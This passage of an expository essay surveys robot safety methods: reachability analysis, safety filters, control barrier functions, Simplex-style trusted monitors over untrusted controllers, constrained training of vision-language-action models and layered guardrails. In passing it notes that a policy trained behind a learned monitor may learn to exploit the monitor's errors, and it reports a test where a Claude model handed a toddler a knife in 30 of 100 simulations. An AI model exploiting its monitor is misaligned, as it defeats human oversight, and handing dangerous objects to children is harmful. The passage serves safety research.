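The idea comes from the study of pursuit. Hsu and colleagues trace it to Rufus Isaacs, who worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s. Isaacs showed that the question "does the pursuer catch the evader?" can be answered by working out how close the pursuer gets when both play as well as possible. In robot safety, the robot is the evader and the disturbance is the pursuer. The modern version, *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, computes the value function backwards in time:

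$$V_k(x) = \min\Big\{g(x),\; \max_{u}\,\min_{w}\, V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big\}, \qquad V_H(x)=g(x)$$

The function f gives the next state after action u and disturbance w, and H is the number of future steps the calculation covers. When no steps remain, the value equals the current margin. Each pass then extends the calculation by one step.

A robot in a corridor marked out in squares shows what the passes do. At each step, the robot can slow down by one square per step before it moves. It is two squares from a wall and moving at three squares per step. With no look-ahead, its value is 2, its distance from the wall in squares. After one pass the value is 0, because even if the robot brakes, it moves two squares and touches the wall. After two passes the value is −1, because the robot reaches the wall at a speed of two and can only slow to one before it moves again. Further passes leave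 the value at −1, so this state is outside the maximal safe set. If the robot had started three squares away at the same speed, it could have stopped exactly at the wall.

For a real robot, the calculation usually covers a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, position and speed along a line require 10,000 points, and six variables require a trillion. The seven-jointed arm that learned from people's pushes has at least fourteen variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and would need 10²⁸ points even without including a person's position. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. Splitting a system into smaller parts helps with some robots, but for most, engineers settle for a safe set smaller than the maximal one, or for an approximation.

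### A filter that works with any policy

A smaller safe set is enough to build a safety filter, which consists of a fallback policy, a monitor and an intervention rule. The fallback policy, such as braking, is designed only to avoid failure. The monitor checks whether the fallback would still avoid failure after the task policy's proposed action. The intervention rule allows the action if it passes this check and otherwise replaces it with one that does, which may be the fallback's own action.

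If engineers could compute the maximal safe set exactly, they could build a perfect filter, which would block only the actions that might immediately take the robot out of that set. Hsu and colleagues show that the best policy behind such a filter would do the task as well as the best policy that obeys the constraint without a filter. One team could then train the policy purely to deliver tea, while another built the filter without knowing what the robot's task was.

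Real filters are more restrictive than this, but the guarantee doesn't depend on perfection. Write Δ(x, u) for the monitor's score, and Ω_fb for the set of states from which the fallback keeps the robot out of F for ever. The monitor is correct if

$$\Delta(x,u)\ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x\notin F \;\text{ and }\; f(x,u,w)\in\Omega_{\text{fb}} \;\text{ for every } w$$

The theorem is that if the fallback passes the monitor's check in the starting state, the filtered robot never enters F, whatever policy proposes the actions. The proof is by induction. The fallback works in the starting state, and the filter allows only actions that lead to states where the fallback still works, so it works at every step. The fallback has to remain available even if the robot never uses it.

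The implication runs in one direction only. A monitor may reject actions that were in fact safe, and a filter that then switches to the fallback stays safe but loses time. It must never approve an action that was unsafe. The guarantee rests on six assumptions in all:

1. The robot starts in a state from which the fallback works.
2. The model f, with its bounds on disturbances, covers everything that can happen next, including what people nearby may do.
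3. The true state is among those that the robot's sensors lead it to consider possible.
4. The failure set contains the harms that matter.
5. The monitor never approves an unsafe action.
6. The filter finishes its check in time at every step, and neither a fault in the policy nor an intruder can alter or bypass it.

None of these mentions the policy's goal, its training or its accuracy, and that is what makes the approach attractive.

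Hsu and colleagues apply the theorem to a robot exploring a building without a map. The robot knows its own position, and its sensors identify nearby space that is definitely free. The filter rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to stop within the space already identified as free. The robot will not hit a wall whatever policy it follows, even a random one. This guarantee holds only if free space stays free, so it covers walls and furniture but not a crawling toddler. To account for a toddler, the engineers need a bound on how fast she can move, and they have to check the space she might reach as well as the space she occupies.

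How much freedom the policy has depends on the quality of the fallback. If the car's fallback can only brake, the filter has to intervene at least 75 metres before the queue, but it can wait longer if the fallback can also steer into an empty lane. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filter designs by the states in which each one does not intervene.

Stopping is not always safe. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circling path as its place of safety. For a spacecraft, they suggest an orbit that stays clear of others. A home robot that freezes while holding a hot mug above a child's head has avoided a collision but is not in a safe state.

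### Braking for a person

When a robot's motion is simple enough, an engineer can write down a safe set as a formula and skip the grid. Consider the tea robot on its way back to the kitchen with nothing to spill, so that it can brake harder than before. It is at distance d from a person who is standing still, moving towards her at speed v, and it can brake at up to a. Its acceleration u is the action, and it is negative when the robot brakes. The stopping distance is v²/(2a), so the spare distance after a full stop is

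$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The robot can still stop in time whenever h is zero or more. For this robot, h is also the safety value function, because full braking is the best action and keeps the robot at a minimum distance of d − v²/(2a) from her. Hobbs and colleagues use the same function, apart from a factor of two, for a car approaching a wall.

To keep h from becoming negative, the engineer limits how fast it may fall. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so

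$$\dot h = -v - \frac{v}{a}\,u$$

A function h is a *control barrier function* if, everywhere in the safe set, the robot has some available action that satisfies

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

for a chosen positive constant α. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall approaches zero too. A quantity that obeys this rule shrinks no faster than an exponential decay, so if it starts positive it stays positive. Substituting the expression for the rate of change and solving for u gives a limit on the acceleration of a moving robot:

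$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

Suppose the robot is moving at 2 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and has α = 1 per second. Its stopping distance is 1 metre, and the limit at different distances is:

| Distance d | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | 2 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 (may hold its speed) |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² |
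| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | −1.5 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 m | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

As long as h is at least zero, the right-hand side is at least −a, so full braking always satisfies the limit. Without this property, a filter could have no permissible action, and the guarantee would fail.

The constant α sets how gradually the robot brakes. With α = 2, the robot may hold its speed until it is 2 metres away, and then has to brake more sharply. With α = 0.5, it must already be slowing at 1.5 metres per second squared when it is 2 metres away. In both cases, the robot must brake fully once it is 1 metre away.

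The derivation assumes the robot checks the limit continuously. At this speed, a robot that checks twenty times a second travels 10 centimetres between checks, so a practical filter adds some margin.

### Changing the action as little as possible

The limit rules out some actions and leaves the rest to the policy. When the policy proposes an action that breaks the limit, the filter picks the nearest one that doesn't, by solving

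$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u\in U}\; \lVert u - u_{\text{task}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

U is the set of actions the motors can carry out, and u_task is the action proposed by the policy. For many robots, as in the braking example, the rate of change of h is linear in the action. The problem is then a *quadratic program*, which computers can solve quickly and reliably enough to repeat at every control step.

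In the corridor, the filter returns the smaller of the proposal and the limit. At 2 metres, a proposal to speed up by 0.5 becomes braking at 1, and a proposal to brake at 1.5 goes through unchanged. When the robot can move in two directions, the program can limit its approach to a person while keeping its sideways motion. For example, suppose a small, slow robot can change its velocity almost at once and must stay at least a metre from a person. If it is 1.4 metres away, h is 0.4 metres, and with α = 1 it may approach her at no more than 0.4 metres per second. If the policy proposes 1 metre per second towards her and 0.5 sideways, the filter returns 0.4 towards her and 0.5 sideways, and the robot curves around her. If the policy proposes driving straight at her, there is no sideways motion to keep, and the robot creeps towards the one-metre line and stays there.

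Finding a valid barrier function is harder than solving the quadratic program. Hsu and colleagues describe it as an open research problem, and say that existing methods work only for restricted classes of system and scale badly. One response is to start from a simpler model of the robot. *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (2024), a tutorial on flying, legged and wheeled robots, shows how to build barrier functions for complicated machines from barrier functions for simpler ones. An engineer might work out safe speeds for a walking robot by treating it as a point sliding across the floor, and then account for how closely the legs can follow those speeds.

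### A trusted controller and an untrusted one

Software engineers developed a similar design because they wanted to use complex programs that they could not verify. In 2001 Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published a solution called the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs a complicated, high-performance controller with a simple, trusted one. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a way to keep the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complicated one.

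Sha explains the principle with sorting. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove it for a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A short verified routine then checks that the result is in order, which takes far less work than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the system sorts correctly even when the fast program fails.

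Nobody can check directly whether a command to a robot is the right one, but a monitor can check whether the trusted controller could recover from the resulting state, and this is enough for safety. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller designed for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. When the sophisticated controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

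*Runtime assurance* is the general name for such arrangements, in which a trusted monitor watches an untrusted controller. The controller can be human, as with the system that pulls F-16 fighters out of a dive when the pilot does not. Hobbs and colleagues describe two basic versions of the switch, both of which begin by predicting the state that the proposed action would produce.

1. In the region-based version, engineers work out a safe set in advance. If the predicted state is inside it, the action goes through. If not, the trusted controller acts.
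2. In the simulation-based version, the computer simulates the trusted controller from the predicted state. The action goes through if the simulated path avoids failure and ends in a small set known to be safe, such as standing still in a clear space.

The region-based version needs little computing while the robot moves but is hard to set up for a complicated machine. The simulation-based version avoids most of that preparation and handles changing surroundings better, though prediction errors grow as the simulated path gets longer. It also doesn't require the trusted controller to be fully reliable, because if the controller fails to find a safe path at some step, the robot can follow the last path that passed the check. Even a neural network can therefore propose the paths, provided that something simpler checks them.

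Switching can make a robot jerky. If the policy keeps trying to leave the safe set, control passes back and forth between the two controllers, and this chattering wears out motors and alarms passengers. Hobbs and colleagues recommend the quadratic program as a smoother alternative. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, instead list chattering as a drawback of filters that optimise as they go. Their objection to Simplex is that the policy gets only as much freedom as the region certified for the trusted controller. Their remedy for mobile robots is to keep several trusted controllers, work out the safe region for the current conditions while the robot is running, and switch to whichever controller suits those conditions. The robot stayed safe both when they injected faults and when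 the untrusted controller was trained by imitating demonstrations, the basic method behind many vision-language-action models.

A second copy of the policy would not have the same effect, because both copies would make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy gives weak protection against faults that learned components share. Simplex instead pairs different algorithms, and the paper applies this idea to the robot's perception.

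The trusted parts also need protection. Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, that the simple component always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault they have planned for. A filter that shares a computer and memory with a compromised policy may meet none of these conditions.

### Wet floors and missing harms

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the robot's model, its estimate of the state and its failure set. The model is the easiest of these to get wrong without noticing. At 2 metres per second and 1 metre from a person, the robot in the braking example is just inside its safe set. If the floor is wet and the wheels can manage only half the assumed braking, the robot needs 2 metres to stop. It will hit the person at 1.4 metres per second, even though the filter commands full braking all the way.

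*Applied Safety Critical Control* (Gurriet, 2020), a dissertation from a leading group in the field, describes a gap between theoretical results and real robots. Very little of the theory was in use, and engineers typically set safety margins by experience or rule of thumb.

The standard reply is to build the uncertainty into the model. If the engineers know that the robot always brakes at 1 metre per second squared or more, they put a = 1 into h, and the robot keeps 2 metres clear at this speed. If the person may also walk towards it at 1 metre per second, she can cover another 2 metres in the two seconds it takes to stop, so the robot must start braking at least 4 metres away to stop before they meet. The guarantee holds again, but the distance is four times the original, and a robot with such margins might hardly move in a small kitchen.

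Hsu and colleagues answer the complaint that control engineers promise absolute safety by pointing out that every guarantee applies only within an operational design domain, a specified set of operating conditions. Many of these conditions are unusually easy to test. A technician can check the assumed braking distance on a wet floor in an afternoon, whereas no comparable test exists for whether a robot has understood what a family wants. How people will move is much harder to bound, and for that control engineers need a model of human behaviour, as alignment researchers do.

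Errors in the state estimate are harder to handle, because the filter usually has no independent way to detect them. If the sensors place a person 3 metres away when she is 2 metres away, the filter may let the robot hold its speed when it should be braking. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) addresses one version of this problem. The robot keeps several estimates of its state, each ignoring a different group of sensors that might be faulty or under attack. It looks for an action that satisfies the barrier condition for all of them, with a margin for error. When the estimates conflict too much for any such action to exist, the robot compares them and discards the suspect ones. Under the stated conditions, it stays safe with a chosen high probability. In tests on a mobile robot avoiding obstacles and a spacecraft approaching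 another, this method stayed within the safety limits, while an ordinary learned barrier function did not. The engineers must know in advance which groups of sensors could fail together, and the remaining sensors must be good enough to determine the state.

Learning also offers a way around the problem of dimensions. Instead of filling in a grid, engineers can train a neural network to approximate the safety value function from experience, usually in simulation. A network trained only on whether the robot crashed learns slowly, since it gets no information from anything short of a crash. The margin g lets it learn from near misses as well. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, train on this equation:

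$$Q(x,u) = (1-\gamma)\,g(x') + \gamma\,\min\Big\{g(x'),\; \max_{u'} Q(x',u')\Big\}$$

Q(x, u) estimates the smallest future margin after action u, x′ is the next state, and u′ is the action taken there. The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives a little less weight to the distant future. Without it, the usual training methods may not converge.

They used this method to build guardrails for language models that drove a simulated car, shopped online or advised a simulated driver. The models received descriptions of their surroundings in words, so the filter had to detect danger from text instead of positions and speeds. It predicted failures more accurately than guardrails trained on labelled text, without making the models worse at their tasks. The same filter could be used with different language models without access to their internal workings. Most guardrails for language models only refuse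 to proceed, but a driving system that refuses to steer as it approaches an obstacle will hit it, so the filter also supplied a recovery action.

Such filters extend the approach to robots that no grid could cover. But Hsu and colleagues stress that a filter whose monitor is a trained network comes with no guarantee, because nobody has shown that the network never approves an unsafe action. Statistical guarantees are possible if the robot's working conditions resemble its training conditions, but they make the safety case depend on the policy again. A monitor that makes one mistake in 10,000 on the states that today's policy visits may make far more on those that next month's policy visits, and a policy trained behind the filter may learn to exploit the mistakes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* warns that one natural and widely used way of certifying these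 systems violates the conditions for separating the safety case from the policy.

The more promising combination uses learning for the fallback and keeps the monitor simple. A network proposes an escape manoeuvre, and the computer works out every state the robot could reach while carrying it out, given the bounds on disturbances. If none of those states is a failure and the manoeuvre ends somewhere safe, the original action can go ahead. The network's mistakes don't endanger anyone, although a poor network will cause many needless interventions. The method still requires a model of the robot and its surroundings that is accurate enough for these predictions.

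Few engineers would rely on a filter alone. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller and cannot replace it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly argues that a Simplex-style layer has to cover part of what verification and testing miss, because full verification of realistic learned systems remains out of reach and testing cannot anticipate everything such a system will meet.

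The failure set is the hardest of the three to defend, because better physics doesn't improve it. A filter with perfect brakes and sensors would still have let the tea robot hand the toddler the mug. A compromised policy behind the same filter could not run anyone over, but it could cause any harm that the filter's builders had failed to list. Supporters of limits can reply that collisions, crushing and falls account for much of the serious harm a robot can do, that engineers know how to describe them in terms of distance, speed and force, and that protection against them is worth having even when the robot's goals are wrong. This reply is strong for a factory arm or a delivery robot, but weaker for a robot that cooks, gives out medicine and looks after children, because such a robot can hurt people without hitting them.

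## The case for combining the two

Even a robot with perfectly good values can do harm if it misjudges its surroundings. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always responded well when the situations were described in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to understand what was around them and behaved much less safely. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The tests were meant to expose failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. But a filter that only prevented collisions would not have stopped the robot, because it could deliver the knife without hitting anything.

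Several groups of researchers argued in 2026 that robots need both kinds of protection. They differ on where most of the protection should sit.

In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) rely mainly on safeguards outside the model. They accept that training improves a robot's typical behaviour, but they want separate components to have final control over what it does. Sinha and colleagues call such guardrails "a final, complementary layer" and focus mostly on earlier stages. They want training data to include failures and rare events, though they note that collecting this data may endanger people. They also want robots to keep track of earlier events, such as somebody loosening a jar's lid ten minutes ago, because that changes where it is safe to grip the jar. They add that a robot with no sense of smell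 cannot notice that milk is off before serving it, and that no software check would make up for that.

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, take a position between the two. According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), they recommend explicit written rules for the model, checkpoints at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that covers safety. Their main reason is that a robot's safety depends on context. A chatbot can refuse to explain bomb-making whoever asks, but the same movement that safely pours hot water into a mug is dangerous over a hand. The co-authors differ in emphasis. Barez, one of them, asks in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) for safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

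### What each kind of protection misses

Kim and colleagues divide robot safety into three parts. *Action safety* covers physical hazards such as collisions and excessive force. *Decision safety* covers whether a plan makes sense in context. *Human-centred safety* covers whether people find the robot predictable and whether it does what they meant. Kim and colleagues then consider each place where a builder could put protection and look for what it would miss.

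| Protection | What it handles | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model itself | Typical behaviour, following people's intent | Nothing stops a bad action when the model meets something new |
| Checks on movements | Collisions, joint limits, force | Dangerous handovers, mistaken tasks, harmful intent |
| Checks on plans | Plans that are unsafe in context | Physical errors in carrying them out; a checker built on a language model can also hallucinate or be tricked |
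| Learning about the user | Preferences, trust, predictability | It cannot enforce anything, and people are ambiguous, change their minds and disagree |

They argue against relying on the model alone because nothing would then stop a wrong decision from reaching the motors. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, also from 2026, makes the same point, arguing that training improves average behaviour but does not protect against unfamiliar situations. The knife example shows why a movement check alone is not enough either.

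Kim and colleagues therefore propose a guardrail with two layers. A monitoring layer estimates risk from what the robot perceives, plans and is about to do. An intervention layer acts on those estimates through two gates. The *decision gate* screens plans, and when it blocks one, the robot has to plan again or ask the user. The *action gate* is a safety filter on motor commands. Every plan and command must pass through the guardrail. The guardrail should share no parameters or training objectives with the model it checks, and as little training data as possible.

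### One instruction, two gates

Suppose someone tells a household robot to clear the stove. A language model turns this into a list of steps: grasp the hot pan, carry it to the counter, and put it down on a wooden board. The monitoring layer flags the last step because hot pans scorch wood. The decision gate rejects the plan, and the model produces another that puts the pan on a metal trivet. The gate approves this plan, and the robot starts work.

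Kim and colleagues use the example of a robot carrying a hot pan across a kitchen to show how two sensible checks can combine badly. When the robot is halfway across, a child walks in and heads for its path. If the decision gate has a fixed rule against hot objects near children, it rejects the plan, and the robot stops where it is, holding the hot pan beside the child.

In their preferred design, the monitoring layer translates the danger into a zone around the child that the action gate can keep the robot out of. The zone moves with the child, and its size depends on the hazard. They suggest 1.0 metre for a hot pan and 0.3 metres if the only worry is a bump. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.25 metres to stop, so it would have to start braking 1.25 metres from a stationary child with the hot pan, and 0.55 metres away if the only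 worry is a bump.

The decision gate lets the plan continue as long as the action gate can keep that distance. The robot slows down, goes round the child and puts the pan down farther away. The decision gate rejects the plan or asks a person for help only if the action gate cannot keep the distance. Kim and colleagues call this *conservatism allocation*. They leave the caution to whichever gate can apply it most precisely, because if each gate applied its own strictest rule, the robot could hardly do anything.

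This is only a proposed design, and the example illustrates it but does not test it. Gates in general have some experimental support. *LEASH* (Huang, 2026) describes a system with one gate for the task, one for each action and one for each irreversible operation. Across 92 simulated tasks and 13 on physical robots, the gates reduced harm with all six large models tested, and the robots still completed most of the tasks they had completed without the gates.

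### Putting limits into the training

Another way to combine the approaches is to train the policy under constraints, so that it learns to do the task and stay within limits together. The usual framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*. The designers write a reward for the task and, separately, one or more costs for unsafe behaviour, and give each cost a budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_{i,t}\Big] \le b_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

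Here r is the reward at step t, c_i is the cost of the i-th kind of unsafe behaviour, b_i is its budget, and γ discounts later steps. To solve the problem, training gives each cost a price, called a *Lagrange multiplier*:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; \Big[ J_r(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i \big(J_{c_i}(\pi) - b_i\big) \Big]$$

J_r and J_c are the expected total reward and cost. While the policy exceeds the cost limit, the weight λ rises and safety counts for more in the next round of training. When the policy is under the limit, λ falls. The designers have to say how much unsafe behaviour they will tolerate, instead of guessing the right penalty for a collision as the tea robot's builders did. That limit is still uncomfortable to write down, but it is easier to argue about than a penalty.

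Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this to vision-language-action models. They worked in simulation, with 150,000 indoor scenes, and wrote rules to detect five kinds of trouble:

- getting stuck or repeatedly colliding in tight corners
- hitting an obstacle that the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see
- knocking over fragile things near the target
- dislodging something precarious, such as a knife on the edge of a table
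- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

Each violation counted as 1. The experiments started from a model trained by imitation and compared the method with FLaRe, which improves the same kind of model by rewarding only task success.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per run, FLaRe | Cost per run, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
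| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Total safety cost across the three tasks fell by 83.58%, and the success rate rose by about three percentage points on average. The SafeVLA policy also remained safer on tasks that were practically impossible, with an average cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe, which kept colliding with things without making progress.

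The adjustable penalty for unsafe behaviour mattered. With a fixed penalty, FLaRe found the object only 75% of the time and still had a cost of 4.8. The choice of training scenes mattered too. When Zhang and colleagues trained in simple one-room scenes without the five hazards, cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and success fell to 64.5%. The constraint was the same, but the robot had seen too little of what it was supposed to avoid. A trained-in limit therefore shares some of the weakness of a trained-in goal, because both depend on which situations the designers thought to include.

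When the researchers changed the colours in the scenes, success at picking things up fell by less than three points, but the cost rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Someone tracking only the success rate would have missed this increase, though the cost was still far below FLaRe's in ordinary scenes.

### Why an average is not a limit

The budget in this kind of training applies to expected cost, which is an average over many runs. Suppose the tea robot has a budget of 0.1 violations per trip. One policy bumps a table leg once every ten trips. Another makes 99 perfect trips and then, on the hundredth, presses against a child for ten time steps in a row. Both policies average 0.1 violations per trip, so both are within budget.

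A low enough average cost limits the share of runs that can contain a violation. Any run with a violation has a cost of at least 1, so an average of 0.05 would mean that no more than one run in 20 contained a violation. SafeVLA's average for fetching was 8.1, so every run could have contained one. Zhang and colleagues report that the highest cost in any of their test runs fell from 358 to about 10, but the constraint did not require this reduction.

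A budget of zero would require the policy to commit no violations at all, because costs are never negative. But the penalty for unsafe behaviour could then never fall during training, and it would keep rising for as long as the policy made any mistakes, until the task had little influence on what the policy learned. Zhang and colleagues tried budgets of about 1.2, 2.3 and 5.8 on the object-finding task, which resulted in costs of 1.2, 1.9 and 5.9 and success rates of 82%, 86% and 87%. The cost slightly exceeded the loosest budget, which can happen because training aims for the budget but does not enforce it.

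Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, try to get closer to a limit on every action by training with a learned estimate of the safety value function. Training improves only task performance when the estimate is comfortably positive, and otherwise ignores the task and pushes the policy towards safer actions. The robot therefore never learns to trade safety against task performance within a single situation.

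Camera images don't directly measure how close a robot is to danger, so Tayal and Nambi had a vision-language model score each frame. For navigation, the model answered five questions, including how close the nearest obstacle was and how much room the robot had to manoeuvre. They calibrated the scores using one label per run, indicating whether anything unsafe had happened. Across five test environments, safety cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average, and the success rate was 13 percentage points higher. The finished robot still has no filter, and Tayal and Nambi don't guarantee its safety, because the learned estimate contains errors.

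Limiting every action requires a check that runs while the robot is working. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds such a check to a vision-language-action model without retraining it. A vision-language model uses the instruction and the scene to identify the one obstacle most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. Other software locates the obstacle and encloses it in an ellipsoid, and a control barrier function keeps the robot's hand outside it. In 1,600 simulated episodes, obstacle avoidance improved by more than 50% and task success by nearly 10%.

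A proof also shows that the hand will not hit the obstacle, assuming that the system has picked the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose it and the hand. The proof does not cover a second obstacle or the robot's elbow. The guarantee about movement now depends on a large model correctly identifying what matters in the scene.

### Being ethical and being safe

There is also a philosophical reason to want both alignment and control. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI can be safe without being moral, or the reverse. A rude and dishonest chatbot that can talk only to a few researchers who don't mind is safe but not moral. An AI that follows a respectable moral theory by trying to bring about the most good overall might sacrifice human test subjects to do it.

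D'Alessandro writes about moral rules, whereas Russell's value alignment concerns people's preferences. Aligning a robot with preferences can leave a similar gap in safety. A robot that served its owner's preferences perfectly might take risks with a neighbour's child that the neighbour would never accept.

D'Alessandro argues that if a moral AI causes harm, nobody will be in a position to know that the harm was justified. We would need to be confident that the rules are right, that training instilled them, that the AI applies them correctly, and that it approximates them well when it can't apply them directly. If we were 90% sure of each, and the four were independent, we would be only about 66% sure of them all.

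When moral alignment and safety conflict and the danger is great enough, D'Alessandro would put safety first. One reason is that safety measures, unlike the worst harms, can usually be reversed. This applies well to robots, since caution might delay someone's tea by a minute, but a burn can't be undone. The other reasons apply less well: morality may not settle what we ought to do all things considered, there may be no objective moral truths to align a machine with, and we may owe humanity a loyalty that impartial ethics leaves out. These matter mostly when an AI might decide that the world would be better without us. D'Alessandro grants that something like human morality is plausibly necessary for making advanced AI safe, but claims that it isn't enough.

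### Trouble between the layers

Adding layers helps less if they tend to fail together. Suppose two gates each miss one dangerous plan in 100. If their misses are independent, one dangerous plan in 10,000 will get past both. If half of each gate's misses come from a shared cause, such as a misleading camera image, about one in 200 will get past both, which is 50 times as many.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Large models from different companies may share training data and design choices, so a guardrail built on one may have the same blind spots as the robot it guards. Kim's team suggests cross-checking with separate sensors and calls for ways to measure how independent two models are. In Huang's system, the planner and all three gates instead work from one safety policy. This should keep them from contradicting each other, but if the policy omits a harm, none of the gates will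 check for it.

The joins between layers can also create dangers. Sinha and colleagues warn that when layers represent the world differently or run at different speeds, the robot may do something unsafe that neither layer would have caused alone. The robot frozen with a hot pan is one example. Hu and colleagues describe another, where a plain collision filter treats the bowl the robot is supposed to pick up as an obstacle and keeps the hand away from it. Timing is a problem because large models are slow. If a decision gate takes two seconds to judge a plan, a child crawling at half a metre per second will have moved a metre by the time it finishes.

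Kim and colleagues' answer is to make the action gate extra careful while the decision gate is still working, and to pass detailed information between layers instead of a single risk score. In one of their examples, a warehouse robot is less sure of an object's position in one direction than in others. It keeps an 8-centimetre margin in that direction and 2 centimetres in the direction where it is surest. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, proposes a stricter approach in which each layer comes with a formal statement of what it guarantees to the next, such as a bound on the states it can reach. Without this, Perrier argues, combining safety techniques becomes ad hoc and may have unpredictable effects. The demand is reasonable but hard to meet for a large trained model, and Perrier's worked example is deliberately simple.

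The most awkward objection for Kim and colleagues is that the divisions may be a mistake. A vision-language-action model learns its internal representations from training, and it might learn better boundaries between "what to do" and "how to move" than an engineer would draw by hand. Sinha and colleagues leave open whether such models can learn robust ones. Kim and colleagues doubt that learning alone will be enough, because real-world data contain very few catastrophes, the cases that matter most.

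Even if they are right about that, their own design is much less effective with these models. There is no explicit plan for the decision gate to inspect, so they say that the robot bypasses it. The action gate remains, along with some warning when the model is unsure of its next movement. These would help the robot avoid a glass vase next to the cup it is reaching for, but would do little to stop it from confidently handing hot tea to a toddler. To prevent that, either the model has to avoid such actions itself or the guardrail has to interpret the scene about as well as the model does. Sinha and colleagues suspect that guardrails for general-purpose robots will have to be "safety generalists" themselves.

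## Can safety be written down as limits?

A safety filter needs a failure set. Engineers can describe collisions by distance and force, but many household dangers have no such measurement. A blanket over a chair and a blanket over a space heater can have much the same shape and position, but only the second is likely to start a fire. Sinha and colleagues, who use the heater example, place harms on two axes, which are how much the danger depends on context and how long the harm takes to follow. A collision scores low on both, while an uncut blueberry scores high because the danger depends on the age of whoever eats it and the choking starts after the robot has let go. They consider it infeasible to list every such limit.

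Supporters of alignment conclude that robots will have to learn these limits from people. If so, the control approach faces the alignment problem too, since the robot must work out from incomplete evidence what people would object to. Supporters of control can reply that defining a failure set requires less than defining an objective, because unacceptable outcomes have to be separated from acceptable ones but the acceptable ones don't have to be ranked.

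The list of harmful outcomes may also be short, even if there are endless ways to cause them. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, cite US figures showing that over half of preventable deaths typically happen at home, with falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning as the leading causes. Those five outcomes are easy to list, but it is much harder to predict which of a robot's actions will lead to one of them.

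### Four sources of limits

Bajcsy and Fisac sort their four sources of limits by whether a need is common to everyone or particular to one person, and by whether anybody has stated it. The examples here are from a kitchen.

| | Stated | Unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Common to everyone | Factory rules: never press on a person with more than a set force | Common sense: don't heat a metal bowl in the microwave |
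| Particular to one person | Direct feedback: "I'm allergic to peanuts" | Inferred needs: a man steadies himself on the same chair whenever he stands up, so the chair has to stay there |

Engineers can test rules set at the factory before they sell the robot. Direct feedback has to arrive before the first accident, so a parent must remember to mention a child's allergy before the robot hands out snacks.

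Bajcsy and Fisac suggest querying a large trained model for common sense. They showed GPT-4 a conversation in which a child who is home alone asks a chatbot how to make popcorn, and the chatbot recommends microwaving the kernels in a covered bowl. GPT-4 identified the risks that the bowl might not be microwave-safe and that steam could build up under the cover. They call this evidence anecdotal.

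Inferring a need from behaviour is as hard as inferring an objective, but once the man's need for his chair is a constraint, the robot no longer weighs it against having a tidier room.

### Constitutions for robots

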